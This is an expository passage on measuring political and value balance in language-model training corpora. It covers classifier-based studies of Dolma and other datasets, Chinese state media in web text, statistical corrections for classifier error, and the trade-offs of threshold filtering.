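DeBERTa detects tradition and preservation of nature best, because both have a distinctive vocabulary, and does poorly on abstract values that writers express in many ways. Many of its mistakes come from confusing neighbours on the circle, such as dominance and resources. Coarser labels ought to avoid some of these mistakes. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tried them on the same sentences, and macro-F1 rose to 0.58 for the easiest pair of opposed groups, growth and self-protection.

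An even simpler task is to detect whether a sentence expresses any value at all. DeBERTa's F1 on this task is 0.73, which Yeste and Rosso take as evidence that a network can learn the distinction reliably. But about half of the test sentences express a value, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67.

These labels don't record whether a writer supports or opposes a value, which is a more basic problem for measuring value balance. The annotators did note whether a sentence presents a value as attained or as constrained, but Yeste and Rosso, following earlier work, merged the two. Keeping them apart wouldn't solve the problem. "The new mine has destroyed the wetland" presents preservation of nature as constrained, yet the writer presumably cares about the wetland. Some classifiers are built to detect support and opposition. Epstein and colleagues cite one by Borenstein and colleagues,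 who applied it to Reddit and found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in forums for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy.

The values in a news article often belong to the people in the story, not to the writer. If a minister calls for longer prison sentences and a charity objects, the article contains both positions and may endorse neither. A single label for the article would not record who holds which position. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, therefore attach each label to an actor and record whether the actor's conduct fits the value or contradicts it. Their scheme has 54 fine-grained values in 20 categories. They obtained 168,061 labels from 2,865 English articles, mostly by having several language models propose labels and sending doubtful cases to human checkers.

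### Disagreement between readers

An F1 score is calculated as if the reference labels were right. Epstein and colleagues tested how far people agree on such labels. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and selected about 5,200, favouring posts that seemed to express values. After completing a short training and passing a qualifying test, 1,079 people rated 30 posts each, scoring how strongly a post expressed each of the 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities found universal concern in it and nobody found tradition, but they disagreed considerably about humility.

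Epstein and colleagues measured agreement as the rank correlation between two sets of ratings for the same post. The correlation is 1 if both sets rank the 19 values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and OpenAI's GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| One person and another | 0.201 |
| One person and the average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
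| One person and GPT-4o after training on high-agreement labels | 0.294 |
| One person and a model adapted to that person | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues stress that the figures are low partly because the measure is strict. If one person sees only caring in a post and another sees only dependability, their correlation is slightly negative, although the two values are neighbours on the circle. The calculation also excludes posts that both people rate zero on every value, even though their ratings agree perfectly. Disagreement looks less serious when measured by the distance between ratings. On average, a person's rating was 1.1 points from the average of the others. The distance was 1.6 points for humility and caring but only 0.4 for personal security, perhaps because few posts express it and most ratings are zero.

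Some of the disagreement is systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, how strongly people held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were more likely than others to see humility, stimulation and hedonism.

Systematic disagreement between readers matters most for a corpus-wide figure. If readers differ at random, their errors largely cancel out over 200,000 documents, and the figure can be precise even though the individual labels are poor. But if one panel sees humility in 10% of documents and another in 20%, a larger sample makes each panel's figure more exact without closing the gap. A classifier trained on either panel's labels will reproduce that panel's figure. A figure such as "12% of this corpus expresses humility" is therefore incomplete without a description of the labellers, who were Americans reading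 short posts in the case of Epstein and colleagues' data.

Disagreement is more harmful when developers use the scores to select individual documents. Two reasonable readers would often keep different documents near the cut-off, and averaging over the corpus doesn't correct that.

Value classifiers have so far mostly scored social media, arguments and news. In one of the larger applications that Epstein and colleagues cite, Van der Meer and colleagues scored 11.4 million comments from 19,000 Reddit users. Olmo 3's pre-training web text has about 850 times as many documents after deduplication. The studies of pre-training corpora below measured political leaning, stances on policy and the presence of state media, not Schwartz values or moral foundations.

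### Left- and right-leaning text in six training datasets

Ceron and colleagues examined the training data of three open model families: OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They knew of only one earlier study of political content in pre-training data, which had searched for documents with terms from 32 US Supreme Court cases.

Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling for the large corpora, which gives every document the same chance of selection even when the total number is unknown. The program keeps the first N documents it reads. It then selects each later document, number i, with probability N/i, and each selected document replaces a random one of the N. They left out collections of program code. The preference data were small enough that they used every English document.

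Ceron and colleagues classified the documents with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The prompt lists three criteria (partisan terms, agreement with progressive or conservative policies, and one-sided framing), and the model returns a single number for left, neutral or right. They chose this model after comparing several on 900 news articles, where it had a macro-F1 of 0.74. Qwen2.5 72B had 0.71, and a small network they had trained for the task had 0.59.

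They then tested it on 4,434 articles from the 94 most visited US news outlets of 2019. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees in relevant subjects had rated every article on a seven-point scale, and a third person had settled their disagreements.

| Human label | Articles | Classified left | Classified neutral | Classified right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,148 | 66% | 32% | 1.4% |
| Neutral | 2,659 | 14.1% | 80% | 5.5% |
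| Right | 627 | 5.6% | 28% | 66% |

The classifier seldom confuses left with right. It more often labels partisan articles as neutral, which happens with roughly 3 in 10 of them. It also marks some neutral articles as left or right. Ceron and colleagues consider that share low, but this error matters far more in a corpus that is almost entirely neutral than in a test set where 40% of the articles are partisan. They report no comparable test for blogs, forums or conversations with an assistant.

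The next table gives their results. The last column is the balance B, calculated from their document counts by counting left-leaning text as support and right-leaning text as opposition.

| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | OLMo 2, pre-training | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | +0.47 |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2, mid-training | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | +0.51 |
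| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 200,000 | 3.0% | 1.3% | +0.39 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 200,000 | 3.9% | 1.5% | +0.44 |
| Fine-tuning data | OLMo 2, post-training | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | +0.84 |
| Preference data | OLMo 2, post-training | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | +0.73 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by a factor of 2.3 in RefinedWeb and about 12 in the fine-tuning data. But the fine-tuning data contains hardly any politics. Only 242 of its documents lean right, and most of the rest are exercises. The four web-based corpora are much more alike, although different teams built them with different filters.

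As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets whose leaning they knew from the human ratings. In the Dolma sample, 2,624 documents came from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones. Most of the outlets on their list lean left, so they weighted the documents to compensate. After this correction, the left-leaning share is 59% in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65% in Dolmino. The check supports the direction of the main result without relying on Llama, but it covers only about 1% of the Dolma sample, and the corrected imbalance is far smaller than the one in the table.

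### Where the partisan text comes from

Blogs on BlogSpot and WordPress are the largest source of political documents. The other sources differ between left- and right-leaning text. The percentages below are shares of each side's documents and cover only the 25 most common web domains.

| Source | Left, Dolma | Right, Dolma | Left, Dolmino | Right, Dolmino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 12% | 17% | 7% | 21% |
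| Major news outlets | 11% | 7% | 14% | 1% |

The largest left-leaning news sources in Dolma are the Guardian and HuffPost. Its right-leaning sources include the National Review, the Telegraph and the Spectator, but the online communities FreeRepublic and Townhall are more prominent. In Dolmino, the more strictly filtered text for mid-training, right-leaning documents come almost entirely from blogs. The more prominent exceptions include the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, both Christian fundamentalist.

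The right-leaning share is nearly the same in Dolma (1.5%) and Dolmino (1.6%), but established conservative newspapers have almost disappeared from Dolmino's most common sources. A model could therefore learn a different version of conservatism from each corpus. The two sides also frame issues differently. On climate, right-leaning documents emphasise economic stability, national sovereignty and doubts about rapid regulation, while left-leaning documents emphasise urgency and scientific authority.

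### Stances on eight policy issues

A single left-right label can't show which policies a corpus favours, so Ceron and colleagues also had Llama classify the left- and right-leaning documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on each of eight issues. They calculated each issue's balance as in the formula for B, using document counts.

To test the classifier, two master's students labelled 200 documents from Dolma. Their agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The classifier's macro-F1 averaged 0.65. The balances in this table are approximate because they come from rounded shares.

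| Issue | Support in Dolma | Oppose in Dolma | Balance | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 12% | 1% | +0.8 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Social welfare state | 32% | 4% | +0.8 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Liberal society | 44% | 6% | +0.8 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Open foreign policy | 5% | 5% | 0.0 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Law and order | 11% | 16% | −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 3% | 7% | −0.4 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
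| Liberal economic policy | 5% | 13% | −0.4 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 2% | 7% | −0.6 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The result for liberal economic policy deserves particular caution because annotators agreed least on this issue and the hand-labelled documents show the opposite pattern, with 44 of the 200 supporting such policies and 14 opposing them. The hand-labelled set may contain a larger share of right-leaning documents than Dolma does, which would explain the reversal. The classifier may also misclassify documents on this issue.

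### Do models take the same sides as their data?

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one in favour of free childcare. They presented each statement in six wordings, including a negated and an inverted one, with 12 different instructions. They sampled 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 per statement. They calculated a model's stance on a statement by applying the formula for B to the numbers of agreements and disagreements. The score for an issue gives more weight to statements that the model answers consistently.

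The answers from all the OLMo 2 versions favour the welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. They go against liberal economic policy and restrictive migration policy, and show hardly any leaning on law and order. The base models of all three families answer inconsistently, so their leanings are weak. These leanings are mostly in the same direction, except that Pythia's answers slightly favour restricting migration.

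To compare model and data, Ceron and colleagues correlated the two sets of eight issue scores.

| Model | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | Dolma | 0.88 |
| OLMo 2 base | Dolmino | 0.91 |
| OLMo 2 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 after preference optimisation | Preference data | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2, final version | Preference data | 0.92 |
| Falcon 2 base | RefinedWeb | 0.82 |
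| Pythia base | The Pile | 0.63 |

The reported correlations average 0.87. All except Pythia's are statistically significant, but each is based on only eight data points. With that few points, an observed correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.98.

The corpora are also too similar for the correlations to link a model's stances to its own training data. The issue scores of the four web-based corpora correlate at 0.97 to 0.99, so OLMo 2's stances would correlate with The Pile, which it didn't train on, about as well as with Dolma. For the same reason, Pythia's lower correlation probably has little to do with The Pile. Ceron and colleagues attribute it to Pythia's inconsistent answers.

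The pre-training data and the base models differ on only one issue, open foreign policy. On that issue, the test statements are mostly about the European Union, while the documents are about US trade policy, the war in Ukraine, the Middle East and Guantánamo.

The correlation barely rises from one training stage to the next. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias probably originates in pre-training and survives post-training. They can't tell whether post-training strengthens the bias or merely makes the answers more consistent. They write that their correlation does not establish causality, though they consider it strong evidence that the composition of the data matters. Establishing causality would require changing the data and training a model on the result.

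### Chinese state media in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on a small scale in *State media control influences large language models*. They first looked for text that the Chinese state had written or selected, rather than judging the stance of each document. Their reference collection has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work traced to government scripts, and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

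They compared this collection with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. A document matched if it shared sequences of words with a reference article that were long enough for human readers to generally suspect copying. Of 189 million documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword, while for football and the weather it was close to the average.

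Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, and a filter based on web addresses would miss the rest. A match shows where the wording came from, but not how the page uses it. A foreign newspaper that quotes an official article at length to criticise it could also match.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the models instead. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state texts and checked whether it produced the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX. The models had therefore probably seen such text in training.

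The researchers continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese text from CulturaX. Each version then received the same English-language post-training. All three sets made the answers to Chinese questions more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time.

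When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 random documents both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect was weaker in most other languages and strongest in those that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

Because the three sets differ in a controlled way, this is evidence of cause and effect, unlike the correlations for OLMo 2. However, the model received thousands of scripted articles in a row at the end of its training, whereas in CulturaX such articles are scattered among sixty times as many other documents. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

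Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 gave to the same political questions in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into one language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For other questions the rate was about 50%, as expected by chance. When a language model judged the answers, the rates for questions about China were 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users about Xi or the Communist Party gave similar results.

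A final test covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China even without state influence, and the same may be true of other countries and their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all the results.

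### State media in other languages

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found media articles by web address instead of by matching text, which let them cover far more countries. They took a database of state and public media, which includes independent broadcasters such as the BBC, and extracted every page in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, that came from the outlets' sites. This gave them 118 million articles in 114 languages.

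In the English part of the corpus, state media fell from 0.36% of pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Outlets under government control supplied 39% of these state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The final rise, from about 60%, began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell sharply. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute this fall to publishers blocking web crawlers. They applied the 2025 classification of outlets to all years; with the 2022 classification, the government-controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

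State media supply a much larger share of pages in languages with little web text, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. A high share doesn't always mean government control, since the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from independent public broadcasters.

For Chinese, the share is only 0.2%, about an eighth of the match rate that Waight and colleagues found. The corpora and definitions differ, but most of the gap would be expected if state text circulates mainly on other sites. Known government and news domains held 12% of the matches, and those matches alone would make up 0.2% of CulturaX.

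Neither method detects how censorship affects what private people write. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, gives the example of Russian laws against "LGBT propaganda", which effectively make it a crime to publicly disagree with the state's position. It concludes that Russian-language web text on such topics is likely to overrepresent the official view, whoever wrote it. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian text by topic as well as by web domain.

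## From document scores to a figure for the corpus

The simplest figure for a corpus is the share of its documents that a classifier flags. This share can be wrong because researchers usually score only a sample and because the classifier mislabels some documents. For political leaning, the sampling error is tiny, but the classifier error may be as large as the figure itself.

### Sampling error

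Ceron and colleagues' classifier marked 12,790 of 299,915 documents from Dolma as left-leaning, or 4.26%. For a share p in a random sample of n documents, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The left-leaning share is 4.26% ± 0.07 percentage points, the right-leaning share is 1.55% ± 0.04 points, and the balance B is +0.47 ± 0.01. Even a sample of 10,000 documents would have given the left-leaning share to within ±0.4 points.

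A share of tokens is less certain, because a few very long documents can dominate it. Suppose the standard deviation of document length is three times the mean, and length is unrelated to leaning. The sample is then as informative as about 30,000 documents of equal length, and the interval widens to ±0.23 points.

These intervals cover only sampling error and would be just as narrow if half of the labels were wrong.

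### Correcting for classifier error

Two numbers describe the errors of a yes-or-no classifier. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of documents without the label that it leaves unflagged. If π is the true rate, the flagged documents consist of correct detections and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

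Collecting the terms that contain π gives

observed rate = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for π gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that a corpus with no true cases would produce. The denominator rescales the remainder, mainly to make up for missed cases. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for labels from language models.

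In a corpus of 100,000 documents, of which 1% are toxic, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 would flag 800 of the 1,000 toxic documents and 2,970 of the 99,000 others. The observed rate would be 3.77%, almost four times the true rate, and only 21% of the flagged documents would be toxic. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.0377 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 0.01.

It does so only because the example assumes that the error rates are known exactly. The next table applies the formula to the same observed rate of 3.77% with slightly different assumptions.

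| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 2.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.3% |

For a rare label, sensitivity matters very little compared with specificity, but measuring specificity precisely enough means checking many documents by hand. If people check 500 non-toxic documents, the uncertainty in specificity alone gives a corrected rate of 1% a margin of error of ±1.9 percentage points. Reducing that to ±0.2 points would take about 47,000 documents.

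*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV.

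A negative result means the observed rate is lower than false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers raise similar points, replaces negative results with zero. Edwards and colleagues take the more informative approach of treating them as evidence that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

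Uncorrected rates are common even in medicine. Haile and Kronthaler (2025), in *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity*, reviewed 314 papers on COVID-19 antibodies and found that about three quarters made no correction. The tests in those papers had a median specificity of 99.6%, so the harm was often small. Haile and Kronthaler express the bias of an uncorrected rate as false alarms minus misses:

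bias = (1 − π)(1 − specificity) − π(1 − sensitivity).

With the toxicity classifier above, false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is 13%. The observed rate is too high for rarer labels and too low for more common ones. A table of uncorrected rates for many values will therefore tend to overstate how common the rare ones are relative to the rest.

### The news error rates do not fit Dolma

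In testing, Ceron and colleagues' classifier marked 14.1% of neutral news articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. The calculations below use their published figures, but Ceron and colleagues did not make them.

If Dolma contained no partisan text, a classifier with these error rates would still report left- and right-leaning shares more than three times as large as those actually reported. Correcting the left-leaning share for a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.859 gives −19%.

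The contradiction remains for any other mixture of documents. The classifier marked 5.6% of right-leaning news articles as left-leaning, and a larger share of the other two groups, so any mixture of the three would produce a left-leaning share of at least 5.6%. The observed share is below 5.6% in all six datasets.

The classifier must make fewer such errors on ordinary web pages. This is plausible, because neutral news articles often cover politics, while neutral web pages are more likely to be recipes or manuals. But it means that the error rates from the news test can't be used to correct the figure for the corpus, and nobody has measured the classifier's error rates on Dolma.

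The ratio between the two errors is also a problem, because it is close to the ratio the classifier found in Dolma. On neutral news articles, the classifier wrongly labelled 2.6 as left-leaning for every one it labelled right-leaning. In Dolma, it found 2.75 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If it made errors on web pages 30% as often as on news, in the same ratio, it would label 4.2% of a completely neutral corpus left-leaning and 1.7% right-leaning, which is close to the 4.3% and 1.5% it found in Dolma.

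The classifier could thus produce almost all of the observed pattern by mislabelling neutral text. The ratio of left to right is 2.3 in RefinedWeb, 2.6 in The Pile and 3.1 in Dolmino, and these errors might also help explain why such different corpora have similar ratios.

Dolma contains some partisan text, but the amount of each kind is uncertain. In the next table, the classifier's results for left- and right-leaning news articles stay fixed, and only its unknown error rates on neutral web pages vary. The corrected shares come from two equations like the one above, one for each side.

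| Neutral pages marked left | Neutral pages marked right | Corrected left share | Corrected right share | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 2.2% | +0.48 |
| 1.4% | 0.55% | 4.3% | 1.5% | +0.49 |
| 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% | +0.54 |
| 3.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | +0.10 |
| 3.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% | −0.15 |
| 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | undefined |

If the errors have the same ratio as on news (the second and third rows), the lean to the left remains. If the ratio is more lopsided, the lean shrinks or reverses, and half a percentage point is enough to change the sign. RefinedWeb's balance is even more sensitive to errors, falling from +0.39 to about zero with errors of 2.8% and 1.1%.

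These errors can't affect Ceron and colleagues' separate check by news outlet. That check puts the left-leaning share in Dolma at 59.3% after weighting, a balance of +0.19, compared with 73% among the documents that the classifier marked as partisan. The outlet check has its own weakness, since left-leaning newspapers also print non-political articles, such as football results. Dolma probably leans left by this measure, but the size of the lean is unknown.

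### Labels from the corpus itself

The way to settle the matter is for people to label a random sample of Dolma. Chen and colleagues describe a correction for this situation, called prediction-powered inference. It subtracts the classifier's average error in the labelled sample from its rate in the large one:

corrected rate = rate in the large sample − (classifier's rate − human rate in the labelled sample).

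The formula does not require the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, and it is unbiased no matter how poor the classifier is. Chen and colleagues also prove that it is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

However, a random sample wastes labeling effort when the label is rare. Among 1,000 random documents from Dolma, the classifier would mark about 43 as left-leaning and 15 as right-leaning. It is more efficient to label a larger fraction of the flagged documents and then weight each group by its share of the corpus. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for comments on online platforms, where a classifier sorts the comments into groups and people label a random sample from each. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people assign all the labels used to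 calculate it.

Here is how it might work for Dolma, with invented results for the human readers.

| Classifier's label | Share of Dolma | Documents read | Readers find left-leaning | Contribution to left-leaning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.26% | 1,000 | 500 | 2.13 points |
| Right | 1.55% | 1,000 | 50 | 0.08 points |
| Neutral | 94.19% | 4,000 | 40 | 0.94 points |

The contributions add up to 3.15%, with a 95% interval of ±0.32 points. A random sample would need about 11,500 documents for the same precision, almost twice as many. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the neutral group, which is so large that a miss rate of 1% adds almost a full point to the total. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) states the general condition that every document must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so reading only the flagged documents would not meet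 it.

The same idea works with the training weights w(d). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) estimates the share of views on a platform that go to content that breaks its rules. It samples items for review using their risk scores and view counts, then corrects for each item's chance of selection. In a training corpus, the tokens used in training would replace views.

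For extremely rare labels, even 4,000 unflagged documents may contain no case at all. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. A word search flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. People then checked a sample of the model's answers. Rafe and Das applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the flagged reports, most of which are genuine cases. Across all reports the observed rate is about 0.1%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity would either reduce the estimate to about zero or double it.

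To find what the word search had missed, they ran the model on 499,306 other reports, and people read every one that it marked as positive or doubtful. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. This takes far less reading than having people check a large sample of the unflagged text, but it depends on the model rarely giving a true case a low score, which is more plausible for pregnancy than for political leaning.

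Comparing two corpora requires labels from both, because error rates can differ between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models mark two other models' answers to biology questions. For one marker, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When Fiedler corrected the scores using the same error rates for both models, one comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In his simulations, this shared correction made comparisons worse than leaving the scores uncorrected when the error rates differed widely.

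Errors may also differ between sources within a corpus. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) therefore uses separate human-labelled samples for different types of Reddit forum. Comparing blogs with newspapers in Dolma would also require separate samples.

These methods estimate the rate that a particular panel would have found if it had read the whole corpus, and none of them removes disagreement between readers. Epstein and colleagues argue that value labels have no single correct answer, so no correction can determine which of two disagreeing panels is right.

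### What counts as balanced

B is zero when the corpus contains equal amounts of supporting and opposing text. Other reference points are possible. If the chosen reference has balance B₀, the corpus's lean relative to it is B − B₀.

In the earlier example of a city that might ban cars from its centre, the training text had 7,000 tokens for the ban and 6,000 against, so B was +0.08. The next table compares that figure with four invented references.

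| Zero point | For : against | B₀ | Lean of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 50 : 50 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Public opinion, from a poll of residents | 40 : 60 | −0.20 | +0.28 |
| Expert opinion, from a survey of transport researchers | 70 : 30 | +0.40 | −0.32 |
| Stated norm, that each side gets space in proportion to its council seats | 54 : 46 | +0.08 | 0.00 |

The same corpus can be scored as for the ban, against it or neutral, depending on the reference. In Ceron and colleagues' outlet check, for example, 84% of the 3,110 documents from outlets with a known leaning came from left-leaning ones, a balance of +0.69. Weighting the same documents gives a balance of +0.19, because it moves the zero point from equal numbers of documents from each side to the make-up of the researchers' list of popular outlets, most of which lean left.

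Defining balance as equal amounts of text for each side requires no outside data, but it depends on how someone has divided the question into two sides. It also gives a false factual claim as much space as a true one. Defining balance by public opinion requires choosing a population and a date, which is awkward for an English-language corpus with writers from many countries and years. Public opinion is also measured by counting people, while a corpus is measured by counting text, and a few people write most of it.

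Expert opinion is a sensible reference for factual questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism. When values are in dispute, experts can say what a policy is likely to do, but they have no special authority over how much each result matters. Anyone can read a stated norm, but people who reject the norm will also reject a figure based on it. Measuring the corpus cannot show which reference to use. If developers publish the shares for and against as well as the lean, readers can apply their own reference.

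### One total for several values

A single score for the value content of a whole corpus can also hide strong leanings, because those in opposite directions cancel. For Ceron and colleagues' eight policy issues, the balances in Dolma, before any correction for classifier error, range from about +0.8 for environmental protection to −0.6 for restrictive financial policy. Their average is +0.1, which looks almost neutral, but their average distance from zero is 0.5.

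Much of the cancelling depends on how the researchers named the issues. If they had named one issue "open migration policy" instead of "restrictive migration policy", its balance would be +0.4 instead of −0.4. Ceron and colleagues say restrictive financial policy can belong to either side. If the other seven issues are all scored so that the position usually called left is positive, their average is about +0.5, with the same documents and labels.

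Pooling the supporting and opposing labels for all eight issues under their original names, and then calculating a single B, gives +0.3 instead of +0.1. Pooling gives every document equal weight, so issues with many documents dominate the result. A document on a rare issue counts for more under averaging, because each issue has equal weight.

Opposite leanings can also cancel out within an issue. Dolma contains as much support for an open foreign policy as opposition to it, but the label covers subjects as different as trade, the war in Ukraine and Guantánamo. The net score of zero may therefore combine a lean one way on trade with a lean the other way on Ukraine.

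Both pooling and averaging set exchange rates: how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. Suppose corpus X has a balance of +0.6 on caring and +0.2 on tradition, and corpus Y has +0.3 and +0.6. If caring has weight c and tradition has weight 1 − c, the totals are

X: 0.2 + 0.4c and Y: 0.6 − 0.3c.

X has the higher total if c is above 0.57, and Y if it is below. The corpora contain no information about the right c. Schwartz's definition, which Epstein and colleagues quote, describes values as "varying in importance", so people will disagree about the weights even if they agree on every label. Weighting documents differently, for example by their estimated influence on the model, doesn't help, because it leaves the relative weights of the values unchanged.

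A total can also hide changes in the separate figures. Epstein and colleagues cite a study by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, who had language models rewrite constructive comments from homophobic and Islamophobic discussions. Human annotators found that the rewritten comments put less emphasis on conservative values and more on prosocial ones such as benevolence. With equal weights, these two changes could leave the total unchanged.

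The ranking of two corpora stays the same under all positive weights only if one scores higher on every value. Even then, that corpus is better only for someone who wants more of each value. When neither corpus scores higher on every value, a separate figure for each value shows the trade-offs, and a developer who needs one number for data selection can publish the weights with it.

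## Ways to select data with the scores

Developers who have scored every document can drop documents, change how often each one is used in training, attach labels, rewrite text or add new text. Dropping and reweighting change only the training weights w(d), while the other three methods change the training text itself.

### Dropping documents above a threshold

The developer picks a threshold t, drops every document with s(d) ≥ t by setting w(d) to zero, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model can still learn about the subjects of the dropped documents from harmful documents that the classifier missed and from harmless documents on the same subjects. How much of each remains depends on the classifier's errors.

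Suppose a corpus has N documents, a share π of them is harmful, and the classifier has recall R and precision Q at the chosen threshold. Then

harmful documents left in = Nπ(1 − R),

harmless documents lost = NπR(1 − Q) / Q.

The classifier flags NπR / Q documents, and a share 1 − Q of them is harmless, so removing the flagged documents loses NπR(1 − Q) / Q harmless ones. The next table uses invented error rates for a corpus of 10 million documents, of which 200,000 (2%) are harmful.

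| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Harmful left in | Harmless lost | Harmful share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.90 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.0% |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.60 | 40,000 | 107,000 | 0.4% |
| Low | 0.95 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 760,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes about 1.6 harmless documents for each additional harmful one, and lowering it from middle to low removes almost 22. Only about 4% of the documents that score between the middle and low thresholds are harmful, compared with 20% of all documents flagged at the low threshold. A developer choosing a cut-off should look at the documents that score close to it, since the average precision doesn't show how few of them are harmful.

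As in the earlier example of classifier error, precision falls when the label is rarer. If only 0.2% of the documents were harmful, filtering at the middle threshold would remove 16,000 harmful documents and about 109,000 harmless ones, a precision of 0.13.

A filter removes some kinds of harmless documents more often than others. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that report on harm. If such pages made up 10.6% of the corpus, as in FineWeb, and all the false alarms fell on them, the middle threshold would remove a tenth of them and the low threshold almost three quarters. The model would then learn about riots or eating disorders from a much smaller and less typical set of pages.

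### Seven filters on the same web pages

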